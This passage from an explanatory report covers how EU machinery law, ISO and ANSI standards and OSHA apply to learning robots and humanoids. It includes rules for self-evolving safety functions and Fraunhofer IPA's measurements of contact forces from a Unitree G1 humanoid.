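The Regulation also requires that the control system of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and that it be possible to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A policy that keeps learning after sale could therefore improve how it grasps a cup, but it must not raise the arm's speed limit or shrink the area a laser scanner monitors.

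A manufacturer can easily specify a "defined task and movement space" for an arm that moves boxes between two pallets. The task is much vaguer for a home robot that is supposed to tidy any room, so the manufacturer may have to define the limits by speed, force and forbidden areas.

### When the AI itself is part of the safety function

IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes two categories from the Regulation's list of machinery that needs special assessment: safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers can't certify these systems themselves and must use a notified body.

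The categories depend on what the AI does for safety. If a learned policy moves an arm while a light curtain, a safety controller and STO provide the stop, the policy isn't ensuring a safety function. A learned person detector that requests the stop could fall under the rule. The walking policy in Ding and colleagues' cell could too, if someone sold such a robot, because it carries out the stop.

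It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a neural network that learned during development but no longer changes. Industry associations complained that the unsettled meaning of these provisions made it hard to choose a safety architecture. Depending on the interpretation, a fixed person detector might or might not face the same assessment as one that keeps learning.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. With a conventional function, engineers can use familiar methods to rate the light curtain, the safety controller and the STO circuit, and to show that the AI cannot interfere with any of them. They don't have to estimate how often the AI makes a dangerous decision.

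That approach works only if the conventional function can make the robot safe by itself. It can't do that for a humanoid carrying a child, so engineers also have to assess the learned balance controller.

### Dates and attempts to postpone them

Four European industry associations asked the Commission to delay the Regulation's AI provisions by at least 24 months and its cybersecurity provisions until 11 December 2027. The associations represent makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed both requests. It argued that assessment by a notified body is crucial when AI performs a safety function, and that companies that had not yet prepared would not do so if given more time.

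In March 2026, an updated industry position dropped the request about AI without giving a reason. It kept the request about cybersecurity and included the industry's own estimate that compliance would cost more than one million euros for each platform architecture. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the date the Regulation takes effect.

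A separate amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the EU's AI Act. Before the amendment, both laws could have applied to the same machine, such as one with a vision system that detects people. Since July 2026, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems have no longer applied directly to machinery. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, instead requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle need only one conformity assessment, but notes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

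From January 2027 until those additions apply, manufacturers of learned safety components must meet the Regulation's existing requirements with few standards to help them. EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards adopted under the AI Act.

The Commission listed the 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the safety standards for industrial robots, on 7 September 2026, a year and a half after their publication. It listed them under the old Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces 135 days later, so the standards will probably need a new listing to give manufacturers the same legal presumption of conformity.

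### Robots in public, at home and on two legs

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its scope, as given in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products and service robots in places the public can access. A dancing robot in a restaurant is closer to the scope of ISO 13482, whose revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), covers service robots for both personal and commercial use.

ISO 13482 is a poor fit for a humanoid, though. The standard expects the robot's construction to ensure stability under all circumstances, which two legs can't do, according to *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA.

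ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to close this gap in industry. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. It excludes robots whose travel a person controls entirely, so it could cover a humanoid when its own software decides where to walk but not when someone steers it remotely. It also applies only where the public has restricted access or none, so makers of home humanoids would still have to rely on ISO 13482.

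In June 2026, experts were still commenting on a committee draft of the standard. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025. Fraunhofer IPA also expects publication in 2028. A second part, on integrating such robots into a workplace, is to follow. Novanta writes that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. If the final text follows that approach, it may not specify whether a humanoid should stand still, sit down or lose torque when someone presses the stop button.

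The IEEE study group behind Prather and Keller's report recommended in 2025 that standards bodies divide the remaining work. ASTM International would lead on test methods, IEEE on ways to measure performance, and ISO on safety limits. For example, ASTM might specify how to push a robot during a balance test, IEEE how to score its recovery, and ISO what score is safe enough. The group also wants a common classification of humanoids, so that manufacturers can tell which standards apply to their robots. The group's researchers counted more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies, all of which predate the standard.

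### United States

American standards bodies adopt ISO 10218 as a voluntary standard, ANSI R15.06. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, can still penalise an employer whose robot endangers workers. AIplusInfo, a website about AI, reports that OSHA cites robot incidents under its general rule on machine guarding and under the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

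An employer doesn't break the law merely by ignoring R15.06. But OSHA treats R15.06 as a consensus standard, and it is harder to argue that the industry didn't recognise a hazard when such a standard warns of it. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785-1*, an anonymous online guide, argues that a humanoid's potential to fall is already a recognised hazard, even without a finished standard. This argument is plausible, since ISO is drafting a standard to address that hazard, but it isn't a legal ruling.

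OSHA regulates employers. It can act against a warehouse that lets workers walk beside an unsafe humanoid, or against a robot maker that endangers its own test engineers. It doesn't approve robots before they go on sale or regulate how families use them at home.

### A robot on sale without certified safety functions

Fraunhofer IPA tested a Unitree G1, the same model of humanoid as in Ding and colleagues' cell, and found that it lacked the certified safety functions that collaborative robot arms have. An integrator installing it in a factory therefore can't simply connect a light curtain to a safety-rated stop input, as on an ordinary arm.

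The institute also measured the force when the G1 walked into a gauge at about 1 metre per second. The average peak ranged from 170 to 530 newtons, depending on the direction and the part of the robot's body that made contact. For brief contact without clamping, ISO 10218-2 puts the pain threshold at 220 newtons for the abdomen, 280 for the hand and fingers, and 440 for the thigh and knee.

Arm movements were milder at normal speed. A hand swinging down about 30 centimetres in 0.7 seconds hit with roughly 190 newtons. When the researchers halved the time, the force rose to about 500 newtons. A learned policy that moves the arm twice as fast as expected can therefore make a harmless impact painful. The G1 is a small humanoid, at 35 kilograms, and Fraunhofer IPA warns that larger ones could cause irreversible injuries.

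None of this makes the G1 illegal to use. Fraunhofer IPA advises companies to assess the risks of each application, measure the contact forces, keep people at a distance where the work allows it, and train everyone nearby. It also recommends that everyone be able to reach an emergency stop, but the G1's is on its remote control, which only the operator is likely to be holding.
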